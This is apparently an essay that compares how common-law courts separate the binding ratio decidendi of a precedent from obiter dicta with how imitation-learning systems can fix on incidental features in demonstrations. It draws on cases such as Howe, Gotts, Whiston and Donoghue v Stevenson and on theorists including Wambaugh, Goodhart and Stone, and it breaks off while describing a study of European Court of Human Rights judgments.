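# Separating binding reasons from incidental details when learning behavior from examples

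## What courts and imitating machines take from an example

Following an example means using what someone did in one situation as a guide to what to do in another. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States do this when they apply a precedent, an earlier court's decision on a point of law. Engineers build machines that do it too, by recording people driving, handling objects or answering questions and training a car, a robot or a language model to act the same way.

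In both fields the new situation always differs from the old one. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, observes that two cases differ at least in when or where they happened, and usually in much more, yet lawyers may still treat them as the same. Theorists often describe such cases as the same in "all relevant respects", but someone still has to work out which respects are relevant. Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave as a judge of the UK Supreme Court, asked what following a past decision actually involves if the facts of every case are different. An engineer could ask the same question about a machine that learns to drive from a recording of a human driver.

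### The parts of a judgment, and the part that binds

A typical common-law judgment has five parts: the facts, the issue (the question of law on which the parties disagree), the court's reasoning on that issue, the ruling that settles it, and the result, meaning who won. In many lawsuits, the parties disagree only about the facts, so the decision sets no precedent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit. The trustee wrongly gives the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. She relies on three facts: the recipient received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient paid nothing. The recipient also relies on three: the trustee had good title to the property, the trustee had the legal power to transfer it, and the recipient took it in good faith.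 Suppose the court rules that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying, must give it back. That ruling includes only the beneficiary's three facts, although all six were true.

That ruling matters to later courts because of *stare decisis*, "standing by things decided". *Willers v Joyce* (Neuberger, 2016), a UK Supreme Court judgment, sets out how the doctrine works in England. Supreme Court decisions bind the Court of Appeal and every court below it, Court of Appeal decisions bind the High Court, and High Court decisions bind circuit judges. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own earlier decisions, with a few exceptions. The House of Lords, the country's highest court until the Supreme Court replaced it in 2009, also used to treat its own decisions as binding. In 1966 it announced that it would depart from them "when it appears right to do so", though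 its judges have used that freedom sparingly.

A lower court has to follow a binding precedent even if the judge thinks the earlier court got the law wrong. Most of the text of the earlier judgment isn't binding, so it matters a great deal exactly which part is.

The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, the proposition of law for which the case is authority. The standard English textbook, which Leggatt discusses, defines it as any ruling on a point of law that the judge treats, openly or by implication, as "a necessary step in reaching his conclusion". Any other statement of law in the judgment is an *obiter dictum* (plural *dicta*), a remark made in passing, which can persuade a later court but not bind it. The idea is older than the modern doctrine. In 1672 Chief Justice Vaughan wrote that an opinion given in court is not a judicial opinion if the judge could have reached the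 same judgment while holding the opposite opinion.

This test is hard to apply cleanly in practice because judges rarely label their own ratio, and when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts. A reader has to reconstruct the ratio from the whole judgment and the area of law around it.

A court can avoid following an awkward precedent by distinguishing it or overruling it. To distinguish a case is to decline to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but relied on the gift and used it as security for a loan. The first ruling, read literally, covers her, but the later court may still let her keep the property by adopting a narrower rule that is consistent with the first result. Even a lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision. Overruling removes the earlier decision's binding force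 altogether, and only some courts have the power to do it.

### Duress, murder and attempted murder

All of these moves appear in a short series of English criminal cases on duress, the defense that the accused committed the crime because someone threatened to kill or seriously injure them or their family.

In 1975 the House of Lords held in *Lynch* that a person who helped with a murder but did not do the killing could plead duress. In *Abbott v The Queen* (1976), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered the case of an actual killer. The majority distinguished *Lynch*, meaning that they accepted the decision but declined to extend it to him because they thought the difference between helping and killing mattered.

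In *R v Howe* (1987), two of the defendants, Howe and Bannister, had strangled a man on the orders of someone called Murray, according to the case summary *R v Howe & Bannister*. The House of Lords overruled *Lynch* and held, as the ratio of the case, that duress is no defense to murder, either for the killer or for those who help.

One of the five judges, Lord Griffiths, went further and said duress was no defense to attempted murder either. He argued that attempted murder requires the worse intention, because the prosecution must prove an intent to kill, whereas a murder conviction requires only an intent to cause really serious injury. But none of the appeals in *Howe* depended on attempted murder, so his remark was obiter. His colleagues also differed on the point. Lord Hailsham said the House might have to deal with attempted murder when a case arose. Lord Brandon, who thought the whole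 situation illogical, described duress as a complete defense to every crime less grave than murder, which on its face includes attempted murder.

The case came up five years later in *R v Gotts* (1992). A teenager had tried to kill his mother and said his father had threatened to shoot him unless he did it. The trial judge refused to let him plead duress, so he pleaded guilty and received three years' probation. The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two.

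Three judges in *Gotts* followed the dictum in *Howe* because its reasoning persuaded them, though they were free to reject it. Lord Jauncey, who gave the main speech for the majority, called the remarks in *Howe* obiter and concluded that nothing in the older books or cases settled the question. He then asked why the law withholds the defence of duress from murderers. His answer was the sanctity of human life, and he thought that reason covered attempted murder just as well. He took up Lord Griffiths's argument and illustrated it with two stabbings. One man stabs another, meaning to kill him, but surgeons save the victim. A second man inflicts a near-identical wound, meaning only to injure, and his victim dies because nobody finds him in time. The second man is a murderer and cannot plead duress, and Lord Jauncey saw no justification for letting the first man plead it.

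Lord Lowry, dissenting with Lord Keith's agreement, read the same history differently. He thought the exception for murder had always depended on the result, the "stark fact of death", rather than on the wickedness of the intention. Lord Jauncey thought Lord Hailsham's remark left the question open, while Lord Lowry thought Lord Hailsham had assumed that an attempted murderer could plead duress.

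I find no better illustration of the general difficulty than this split, so it is worth spelling out.

 

A deliberate murder involves both an intent to kill and a death, so a court trying one doesn't need to decide which of them rules out the defense. Attempted murder involves the intent without the death. When such a case arose, five judges with the same precedents split three to two over which one had ruled out the defense in the earlier cases.

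### Learning from demonstrations

Machines that learn by imitation start from demonstrations, which are records of a situation and what an expert did in it. For a driving system, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the data as a long list of pairs. Each pair contains what the driver could observe at a moment $t$, written $X^t = [X_1^t, X_2^t, \dots, X_n^t]$, and the driver's action at that moment, $A^t$, such as steering or braking. The observation might be a camera image, and the $n$ entries are its features.

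The simplest way to use such data is behavioral cloning, which dates back to the 1960s. The engineer trains a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. The training procedure repeatedly compares the model's prediction with what the expert did and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. The engineer then puts the model in control, and it carries out whatever action it predicts.

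Engineers measure two kinds of error. Training error is how far the model's guesses fall from the expert's actions on the pairs used for training. A model could get this error very low just by memorizing those pairs, so engineers also measure validation error, which is the error on pairs held back from training. If both are low, the model has learned a pattern that holds beyond the pairs it trained on.

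The held-back pairs still come from the expert's own driving, but once the model is in control, its own actions determine what it observes next. If it drifts slightly toward the curb and the expert never did, no demonstration shows how to recover, and its next action may well be worse. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The shift can also come from outside the model, as when a car trained in one city drives in another.

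Under distribution shift, it matters which features the model relies on. Suppose the expert brakes at a crossing, and the image shows a red light, a pedestrian, a wet road and a stopped van in the next lane. If vans usually stop when the expert stops, a model that relies on the van will predict braking very well, even on the held-back pairs. The van is a nuisance feature, one that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, and the model's reliance on it doesn't show until a stopped van appears without a red light, or a red light without a stopped van. De Haan and colleagues call the resulting failure causal confusion.

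A bare demonstration contains the facts and the result, but lacks the issue, the reasoning and the ruling that a court's judgment also includes.

### Counting the candidate reasons

The problem that courts and cloned drivers share has a simple mathematical form. Take a situation with $n$ features, and suppose the decision depended on some of them and not on the rest. Each feature is either relevant or not, so there are

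$$2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2 = 2^n$$

candidate answers to the question "what was this decided on?" De Haan and colleagues arrive at this count for the possible causes of an expert's action, and it applies just as well to the trust case. Six facts give 64 candidates. Ten features would give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million.

One example rules out very few of the 64 candidate reasons. In the trust decision, the court may have relied only on the breach of trust, only on the missing payment, or on all six facts together. Background knowledge helps a lawyer narrow these down. Good faith favors the recipient, so it can hardly be a reason for taking the property away from her. If only the three facts that favor the winning side can be reasons for the result, 8 candidates remain. A model looking at a camera image starts without information about which outcome a feature favors.

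A second case can do more if it has the opposite outcome and like cases are decided alike. If it differs from the first in a single fact, that fact must have mattered, which eliminates half of the 64 candidates. If it differs in three facts, any of the three could explain the change, so only the 8 candidates that contain none of them are eliminated. A second case with the same outcome as the first strictly eliminates nothing, however different its facts, so a large number of similar examples can leave almost as many candidates as before.

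The count is also an underestimate, because it assumes that someone has already divided the situation into features. Lamond mentions the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The product was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure people if its maker was careless. Each description would extend the manufacturer's liability to a different set of later cases.

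### Ways to narrow the candidates

Lawyers have long disagreed about which parts of a past decision are binding. Leggatt traces much of the disagreement to two attitudes that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "precedent as edict" and "precedent as example". The first gives priority to what judges said in deciding a case, and the second to what they did. Leggatt thinks English lawyers use an unsystematic mixture of both.

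The more specific theories each suggest a way to build a learner. If the binding part of a case is the rule the court needed to reach its result, the natural method is to change one feature at a time and see whether the action changes. If the decisive facts bind, one might instead gather many examples with varied surroundings and keep the features that go with the action in all of them. Lamond treats a precedent as a decision that some reasons outweighed others in the circumstances, which suggests a learner that records the reasons on each side of every example and works out which ones prevailed. If the authority of a case lies in the principles that justify it, as Lord Mansfield held in the 1770s, the obvious step is to give the learner the demonstrator's reasons along with the actions.

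## The view that the rule the result required is what binds

Several legal philosophers, including Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer, hold that a precedent binds because the court laid down a rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view, a court that decides a disputed point of law both settles the case between the parties and makes a rule for every case of that type. In the trust case, the court ordered a recipient to hand back property and also made a rule for everyone who receives trust property in the same way. Later courts apply that rule much as they would apply a statute.

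The main argument for this view is practical. A rule makes decisions predictable because it ignores differences between individual cases, including some that a judge might have thought important. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away a painting, and the beneficiary and the recipient each consult a lawyer. If the trust case laid down a rule, both lawyers check the same three facts and give the same answer, and the recipient will probably return the painting without a trial. If the case only showed how one judge weighed one set of circumstances, each lawyer can look for new circumstances that help her own client.

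Lord Halsbury accepted that drawback in 1898, when the House of Lords confirmed that its own past decisions bound it. In a passage that Leggatt quotes, he conceded that individual hardship might arise and that lawyers might come to think a judgment wrong. He thought this mattered much less than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question.

People who hold this view differ over how strict the rules are. Alexander, in later work with Emily Sherwin, argues that a rule controls every later case it covers unless a court with the power to overrule it does so. Schauer allows exceptions but presumes against them. Raz lets later courts narrow a rule if the narrower version still supports the original result. All of them agree that a judge-made rule is law because a judge made it, whatever later judges think of its merits. This follows from the practical argument, since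 nobody could rely on a rule that judges dropped whenever they disliked it.

A judge who could decide which of his own remarks were binding would have unlimited power to make law, as Duxbury points out in *The Intricacies of Dicta and Dissent* (2021). He says the usual way to prevent this is to treat only the reasoning necessary to the decision as binding. According to Tyler, in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, most American jurisdictions use the same standard to decide what counts as a holding, the American term for the binding part. Leval (2006), in *Judging Under the Constitution*, considers this a constitutional matter and argues that a court exceeds its power to make law when it passes off dictum as holding.

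### Wambaugh's reversal test

Eugene Wambaugh, an American law professor, turned the idea of necessity into a procedure in *The Study of Cases* (1894). Abramowicz and Stearns (2005) quote his instructions in *Defining Dicta*. He thought even a beginner could follow them. The reader carefully writes out the proposition of law that might be the ratio and inserts a word that reverses its meaning. She then asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed proposition. If it could, the original proposition was not necessary and is dictum.

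The Court of Appeal's *R (Youngsam) v The Parole Board* (2019) is a good test of this, because the appeal depended on what an earlier judgment, *Whiston*, had decided. The authorities had used their discretion to release Whiston early from a fixed prison sentence, under a home curfew, and then recalled him to prison. He relied on Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles a detained person to a speedy judicial decision on whether the detention is lawful.

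The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in 2014. Lord Neuberger, for the majority, reasoned that the sentencing court had already decided that Whiston's detention was lawful for the whole term. Article 5(4) therefore didn't apply to any fixed-term prisoner recalled during the sentence, at least in ordinary circumstances. Lady Hale agreed that Whiston should lose, but only because his release had been discretionary. She thought a prisoner who had been entitled to release would be in a different position.

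Lady Hale's narrow proposition is that Article 5(4) does not apply to a prisoner recalled after discretionary release. It passes the test because Whiston was such a prisoner, and a court that believed Article 5(4) did apply to such prisoners could not have rejected his argument.

The majority's broad proposition is that Article 5(4) does not apply to *any* recalled fixed-term prisoner. The reverse is that it applies to at least some of them. A court could accept the reverse and still dismiss Whiston's appeal, as Lady Hale's judgment shows. The broad proposition is therefore dictum under Wambaugh's test, and Lady Hale likewise called her colleagues' wider views "strictly speaking, obiter dicta".

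A beginner could easily get a different answer by reversing "does not apply to any" into "applies to every". Whiston would then have won, and the broad proposition would pass Wambaugh's test. His instruction to insert a reversing word doesn't specify which opposite to use. The weaker one is logically preferable, because a single exception is enough to make a general statement false.

Five years later the distinction mattered to Youngsam. The authorities had released him as of right after he served the required part of his sentence, then recalled him. Article 5(4) protected him on Lady Hale's view but not on the majority's. The trial judge thought the majority's wider statement was obiter but followed it because the Supreme Court had put it so clearly. The Court of Appeal agreed that Youngsam should lose, but held that the wider statement was ratio. Lady Justice Nicola Davies relied on the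 textbook definition, which refers to what the judge *treated* as a necessary step. Lord Neuberger had worked through the earlier cases and rested his conclusion on the broad proposition, so it was a necessary step in his reasoning even though Lady Hale reached her conclusion without it.

So Wambaugh's test gives the wrong answer here, at least by the standards of the court that decided the question. Abramowicz and Stearns argue that the problem is general, because whenever someone can think of a narrower ground for a decision, the broader ground the court actually gave becomes unnecessary under the test. A law professor could then change what a case stands for by publishing an article with a narrower rationale.

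The difficulty grows if one applies the test strictly. Let $F$ be the set of all facts in a case, and let $S$ be the facts that a proposed rule includes. The rule is that one side wins whenever the facts in $S$ are present. Its reverse is that this side loses at least one case with those facts. If $S$ omits any fact in $F$, the lost case could be one without the omitted fact, so the court could accept the reverse and still decide its own case as it did. Only a rule with $S = F$ passes the test, and that rule would never apply again because no later case repeats every fact.

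### Two grounds for one result

A different problem arises when a court gives two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a court strikes down a statute because it denies people equal protection of the law and also because it denies them due process. If the court had been wrong about equal protection, it would still have struck down the statute on due process grounds, so under the test the equal protection ruling is dictum. By the same reasoning, the due process ruling is also dictum, which leaves the case with no binding ruling.

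Courts mostly reject this. Lord Simonds said in a 1950 case that, under such a test, a case that "decided two things would decide nothing". The US Supreme Court has said that when a decision rests on two or more grounds, none of them is obiter. According to *What is necessary and what is wise* (Hoffstadt, 2025), California's courts generally agree, at least where each ground independently justifies the result.

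Wambaugh recognized the difficulty and hedged his answer. He wrote that if a court finds two errors in the judgment under appeal, and nobody can tell which one it thought conclusive, the case is not an authority of the strongest sort on either. He still allowed it some authority on both, but it is hard to see how his test could give it any.

One could keep the test and make an exception for alternative grounds, or test each ground as if the court had never considered the other. In the example, the court could not have struck down the statute if it had rejected the equal protection argument and never considered due process, so the equal protection ruling would now count. This seems a sensible repair for two separate grounds, but it doesn't help with *Whiston*, where the majority gave a single ground and the dispute was about its breadth. Abramowicz and Stearns also think that anyone who makes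 such an exception still has to explain why necessity should matter at all.

### Looser meanings of "necessary"

Some judges keep the word "necessary" but change its meaning. In a 2001 case in a US federal appeals court, Judge Tashima defended the usual definition of dicta as whatever the result did not require. Judge Kozinski objected that this definition has a problem with alternative grounds. He read "necessarily decided" to mean only that the court had undeniably decided the issue, whether or not it could have avoided doing so. Kozinski excluded remarks made casually or without analysis, but a judge who wanted to rule on an unrelated question could do so carefully and at length, so his reading removes most of the limit that the necessity requirement was supposed to provide.

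Leggatt, who sat in *Youngsam* before he joined the Supreme Court, reasoned differently. He quoted an earlier book by Duxbury, which argues that judges often treat a ruling as their "preferred means" of reaching a conclusion rather than the only possible means. Leggatt concluded that "necessary" cannot mean logically or causally necessary. In his view, the ratio is part of the best or preferred justification for the result, and it is necessary in the sense that a different rule would make that justification weaker. He admitted that deciding this takes judgment and that no simple rule or algorithm can settle it.

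Abramowicz and Stearns drop the requirement that a holding be necessary to the judgment. They define a holding as the propositions along the court's "chosen decisional path or paths of reasoning" that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. Everything else is dicta. Two independent grounds are two paths, so both bind. The majority's broad proposition in *Whiston* was on the path the majority took, so it binds too. Lord Griffiths's remark about attempted murder in *Howe* did not lead to the judgment in any of the appeals, so it is still a dictum.

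This looks like the best of the repairs, since it gives the answers that courts give in all three cases and still prevents a judge from making law about an unrelated dispute. It also requires a reader to have the court's own account of its reasoning, because she has to know how the court reached its result. Wambaugh's question was only what the court *could* have decided, which she can try to answer from the result and some logic.

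### When the judgment does not state the rule

Critics object that judges can hardly be laying down rules, because they seldom say which part of a judgment is its ratio and their wording does not bind later courts. The words Parliament enacts, by contrast, are themselves the law.

Leggatt illustrates the contrast with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian case in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbor's mine. The court held the reservoir's owner liable without proof of fault. Lawyers have spoken of "the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*" ever since, and have argued about what it covers, such as whether it applies only to abnormal uses of land. He says these arguments are not just about the meaning of the words the judges first used to state the rule. Even a lower court can sometimes narrow a rule. In *Youngsam* he mentions a 1996 decision in which a Court of Appeal judge controversially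 read an unstated limit into a unanimous House of Lords ruling.

Defenders of the rule view answer that statutes need interpretation too. A lawyer has to work out what a statute requires from its text, and the rule she arrives at is not identical to the words on the page. Legal systems have elaborate conventions for interpreting statutes but nothing comparable for judgments, so rules drawn from cases tend to be vaguer. They are still rules, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts.

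That answer seems right, though vagueness does weaken the argument from predictability. It helps less when a judgment contains no reasoning to interpret. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, gives the example of *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which the whole judgment was one sentence ordering judgment for the defendants. A reader cannot find a ratio there if the ratio is the rule the judges relied on, yet generations of lawyers have debated what the case stands for. Lücke prefers Arthur Goodhart's theory, which derives the ratio from the facts the judge treated as material. Lord Dunedin said in 1928 that a clear ratio binds, but that no court has a duty to extract an unclear one "with great difficulty" just to be bound by it.

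### What a learner would need

Bare demonstrations are like judgments that, as in *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, give a result without reasons. An engineer could try to recover the reasons with something like Wambaugh's test, changing one feature of a scene at a time and checking whether the driver still brakes. She would soon run into the problem of alternative grounds. Suppose a driver stops at a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian in the road, and would have stopped for either. The driver still brakes when only one of them is removed, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, when the driver could have told her that both did.

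The repaired rule view therefore supports a different method, in which the engineer gets the reason from the demonstrator and trains the model on it along with the action. She would need the reason the driver acted on, which may not be the narrowest one that would explain the stop. She would also need to know how far that reason extends. A driver who brakes for a child might be following a rule about children, about people, or about anything large enough to damage the car. The braking fits all three rules, just as the dismissal of Whiston's appeal fitted both Lady Hale's proposition and the majority's.

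The driver may also want to mention things she does not intend as rules. Devlin J allowed for this in *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). He said that when a judge gives two reasons for a decision, both bind, but that a judge may add further reasons merely as guidance if he isn't sure enough of them to give them full authority. He thought only the judge who gave the reasons could decide which were binding, and that later judges had to work this out from his language. A model trained on a driver's explanations would likewise depend on her words, so if she misdescribed why she stopped, it would learn the wrong rule.

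## The view that the decisive facts bind, and the reply that later courts choose them

Judges misdescribe their reasons too, and later courts often follow the decision anyway. Arthur Goodhart, who taught law at Oxford, based a theory of precedent on this in a 1930 article. He argued that the principle of a case is its outcome given the facts the judge treated as material, meaning those the judge thought the outcome depended on. In his view, the judge's statement of the rule is only evidence of which facts those were.

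According to *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (2018), an essay named after his article, one of his examples was *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). In that case, a butcher's servant sued his master over an accident at work and lost. The decision was still good law in 1930, although the court had given the wrong reasons for it.

A judge may also state a rule too widely, too narrowly or not at all. Lücke cites the *High Trees* case (1947), where Denning J said that a promise binds the person who made it if he meant the other side to act on it and they did. Four years later a divorced wife tried to sue on such a promise, and the Court of Appeal cut the principle back. Lord Halsbury had warned in 1901 that the particular facts of a case qualify any general statements in the judgment. If facts can override the judge's words in this way, Goodhart had some reason to think that the facts mattered,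 not the words.

### Finding the material facts

In *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925) a woman died of shock after a careless driver's vehicle threatened to kill or injure her child, and her husband recovered damages. Goodhart asked whether it was material that she was the child's mother. If the judge treated her being the mother as immaterial, the case also covers a stranger who dies of shock at the same sight. Goodhart wrote that "it is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law", because the fewer facts a judge treats as material, the more later cases his decision covers.

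Goodhart's guides for finding the material facts are mostly defaults. The identity of the parties, the time and place, and the kind or amount of property in dispute are immaterial unless the judge says otherwise. If the judge leaves out a fact that appears in the record, the reader presumes he thought it immaterial. If he sets out the facts without saying which are material, they all count. If he gives no opinion, everything in the record counts except what is plainly irrelevant. A conclusion based on facts that the judge neither found nor accepted is a dictum, so Lord Griffiths's remark about attempted murder in *Howe* doesn't bind on this theory either.

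These defaults produce a ratio even for *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, where the judges gave no reasons. The parties had agreed on a sale of cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton from the December one, and the court found for them. Removing the names, dates, port and cotton leaves a contract whose description fits two different things, where the buyer meant one and the seller offered the other. The ratio is then that such a buyer need not pay.

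Another of Goodhart's guides conflicts with what courts do. When judges agree on the result but differ over the material facts, Goodhart would limit the case to the sum of all the facts that any of them held material. In *Whiston*, the ratio would then include the discretionary release, which Lady Hale held material. Youngsam would have fallen outside that ratio, but the Court of Appeal applied the majority's wider statement to him.

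### Two ambiguous words

Goodhart's theory set off a debate in the *Modern Law Review* in the late 1950s. J. L. Montrose objected that "facts" can mean particular facts or classes of facts. The snail in one Scottish woman's ginger beer will not appear in another case, so a rule has to mention some class that the snail belongs to, such as harmful things in drinks, and somebody has to choose the class. Lücke says that Goodhart's reply ignored this point.

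Lücke's own answer is to keep the particular facts, detach them from their date, and compare them directly with the facts of the new case. The later judge doesn't need a general rule, only to decide whether the new facts support the same outcome at least as strongly as the old ones did. If they do, the precedent binds him. Suppose *Hambrook* had concerned a stranger who died of shock, and a mother's case came next. A judge who rejected the mother's claim because she was related to the child would be defying the precedent, since the relationship makes her claim stronger. *Hambrook* actually concerned a mother, so a stranger's later claim would be weaker, and a court could allow it but wouldn't have to.

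The word "material" has a similar problem. A fact can be material because it helps justify this decision, or because it belongs in the best rule for future cases. In *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867), an employee committed a fraud that benefited his employer. Willes J said that an employer is liable for frauds committed in the course of the work "and for his master's benefit". In 1912 the House of Lords dropped the quoted words from the rule and criticized him for including them. Lücke thinks the criticism was unfair because the benefit made it easier to justify holding the employer liable, so it was material in the first sense even though it turned out not to belong in the general rule.

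Lücke prefers the first sense, so he gives judges less power than Goodhart did. A judge who could bind later courts on claims by strangers just by announcing that motherhood was immaterial would be legislating. In Lücke's version, the ratio keeps every fact that significantly supported the result, and later courts may extend it to weaker cases if they find a separate justification.

This version is harder to abuse than Goodhart's, but it only works when judges agree on whether a difference between cases strengthens or weakens a claim. In *Gotts*, Lord Lowry thought an attempted murderer had a stronger claim to the defense of duress than a murderer, and Lord Jauncey disagreed, so each of them would reach the answer he already held by applying Lücke's test.

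### One snail, many rules

Julius Stone, a legal philosopher who taught in Sydney, thought the search for a single binding ratio was an illusion. His argument is easiest to see in the House of Lords' ginger beer case, *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), also titled *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*. According to Lord Buckmaster's account, a friend bought Mrs Donoghue the bottle on 26 August 1928, and nobody could have detected the snail inside until she had drunk most of the ginger beer. She said she suffered shock and severe gastroenteritis, and she sued the manufacturer. At that stage the judges had to assume her allegations were true. They held by three votes to two that a manufacturer in that position owes the consumer a duty of care. One of the parties died before the trial, so no court ever determined whether the bottle had contained a snail.

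The ginger beer fits both narrow and very broad descriptions, and the official report contains more than one. The summary at its head refers to "a product intended for human consumption". Lord Atkin, in the majority, wrote of "products", without mentioning consumption. He also proposed a much wider principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbors, meaning anyone they ought to have in mind as likely to be affected by their actions.

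The choice between these descriptions soon mattered in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), where a man developed severe dermatitis from chemicals left in woollen underwear. Lord Atkin's wording naturally covers underwear, but the summary's does not. The Privy Council saw no relevant difference between swallowing something harmful and wearing it, and held the manufacturer liable.

The number of possible rules grows quickly once each fact has several descriptions. If fact $i$ can go into the ratio at any of $k_i$ levels of generality, or stay out of it, a case with $n$ facts has

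$$(k_1+1)(k_2+1)\cdots(k_n+1)$$

candidate ratios, counting the one that leaves everything out. The earlier count of $2^n$ is what this gives when each fact has only one description.

Consider just four facts of *Donoghue*, with some plausible levels for each:

- the product: ginger beer, a drink, a consumable, or an article for human use
- the defect: a decomposed snail, noxious matter, or any hidden danger
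- the packaging: an opaque bottle, or anything that prevents inspection
- the harm: gastroenteritis, damage to a person or their property, or any loss at all

That gives $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 = 240$ candidates, against 16 if each fact could only be included or left out. Stone imagined a report with nine facts. With one description each, they give 512 candidates, and with four levels each, they give $5^9$, nearly two million.

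Goodhart would reply that the judge's own treatment of the facts settles the level of generality. But judges seldom say which level they are using, and Lord Atkin used more than one in the same speech. Stone added that finding the right level would not help much, because a ratio made of facts, read strictly, binds only a later court whose case matches in every respect, and no case does. The later court therefore always has to decide whether the facts that match matter more than the facts that don't, a freedom Stone called the "leeways of choice".

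A determined judge can narrow an earlier decision considerably by choosing which of its facts were decisive. Leggatt recalls that Lord Denning disliked one House of Lords decision and described it as a decision about a paint shop. Denning said it might bind his colleagues if another such paint shop ever came before them.

Stone thought lawyers didn't notice how much they were choosing because they used *ratio decidendi* to mean two things. Sometimes they meant the reasoning by which the first court reached its decision, which is a matter of historical fact. At other times they meant the reasoning that a later court has to follow. The record shows that Lord Atkin reasoned from a duty to one's neighbors in 1932. But the judges of 1936 had to decide whether that reasoning applied to underwear, and learning more about what he had been thinking couldn't have settled it.

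### Reasons that come after the decision

Stone was building on the American legal realists, according to a review of his last book, *Julius Stone, Precedent and Law*. The realists were mostly law professors and judges of the 1920s and 1930s, and they doubted that published reasons were reliable even as a record of how judges reached their decisions. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described in 1929 how he would study the materials of a case, brood over them, wait for a hunch about the right result, and then work out the legal justification. If many judges work like this, a published judgment is a defense of the result and may leave out what produced it.

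This is a problem for Goodhart as well as for the rule view. He told readers not to trust the judge's reasons, but he relied on the judge's opinion to show which facts the judge treated as material. A judge who finds his reasons after deciding the case can also choose convenient facts.

I don't think the charge defeats either theory, though. It concerns what caused the decision, while the doctrine of precedent concerns what the court committed itself to, and a court can commit itself to a reason it thought of late. Having to publish reasons may also stop a judge from acting on a hunch he finds he can't defend.

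Samek's 1964 article *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi* took the sceptical argument further. He rejected what he called the static model of judging, in which a judge sorts new facts under existing rules and obeys whichever rule covers them. Legal rules are open-textured, meaning that nobody has settled in advance exactly which cases they cover. In Samek's view, such a rule can't work as a command, so the idea of a binding ratio is a fiction.

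The obvious objection is that most rules have a clear core. *Donoghue*, for example, undoubtedly covers another snail in another bottle of ginger beer. Samek answered that a rule confined to situations like that would be a different, narrower rule with its own uncertain cases.

Rupert Cross, who wrote the first editions of the textbook Leggatt discusses, defended the binding ratio but conceded that what a case stands for can change as later judges interpret it. Samek took this as an admission that a case has no binding ratio. A. W. B. Simpson, another Oxford lawyer, objected that if later courts construct the ratio, it makes no sense to accuse a court of misunderstanding one. Samek replied that a court can misunderstand the rule an earlier judge laid down whether or not that rule binds anyone.

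Samek instead proposed a dynamic model, in which a judge chooses between the arguments that the two sides have built from the authorities. The judge must still follow the earlier cases, distinguish them, or overrule them if he has the power, with due regard to the rank of the courts that decided them.

Samek's premises seem right, but his conclusion is too strong. If someone tells a driver to slow down near schools without saying how near, a driver who speeds past the school gate has still clearly disobeyed. Samek accepted that statutes are open-textured, and they still bind judges. He also allowed that some decisions leave almost no room for choice, such as a 1948 ruling that the National Anti-Vivisection Society did not count as a charity for income tax. He thought such decisions rarely matter in court because only a badly advised party would challenge them. But they still guide people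 who decide not to sue because of them, even though those disputes never reach a judge.

### How far the judgment narrows the choice

Stone counts every logically possible rule, but a reader of a judgment can rely on more than logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a court's reasoning tends to support one level of generality over another, and that lawyers read a ruling in the context of the surrounding law. It accepts that the level will still be unclear in some cases.

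This context rules out most of the candidates in *Donoghue*. Lord Atkin's narrower statement relied on the manufacturer sending goods out in a form that gives nobody a reasonable chance to examine them before the consumer does. That reason applies to any hidden danger and any packaging that prevents inspection, so it isn't limited to ginger, liquids, snails or the stomach. It leaves open whether the product must be a consumable or can be any article for human use, and whether the harm must be damage to a person or their property or can be any loss, so 4 of the 240 candidates survive. English courts at the time generally refused claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, which rules out the widest reading of the harm and leaves two candidates.

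Those two differ over whether the product has to be a consumable, which is also how the summary in the report differs from Lord Atkin's words. The judges in the underwear case did have a choice, but only between two rules, or a few more if the list of facts were less tidy. Stone could fairly answer that the surrounding law consists largely of other precedents, each with its own levels of generality. But a reading has to fit all of those precedents together, and far fewer readings can do that than can fit one case.

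There is some experimental evidence that a court's reasoning gives later judges information that the facts do not. In *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) studied the European Court of Human Rights, which has no formal doctrine of *stare decisis* but in practice relies on its earlier cases. Its judgments have separate headings for the facts and the law. The researchers trained one model to predict which articles of the Convention a state had violated, using only the facts of the new case. A second model also received the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases cited in the judgment. A third received the arguments and outcomes of those cases.

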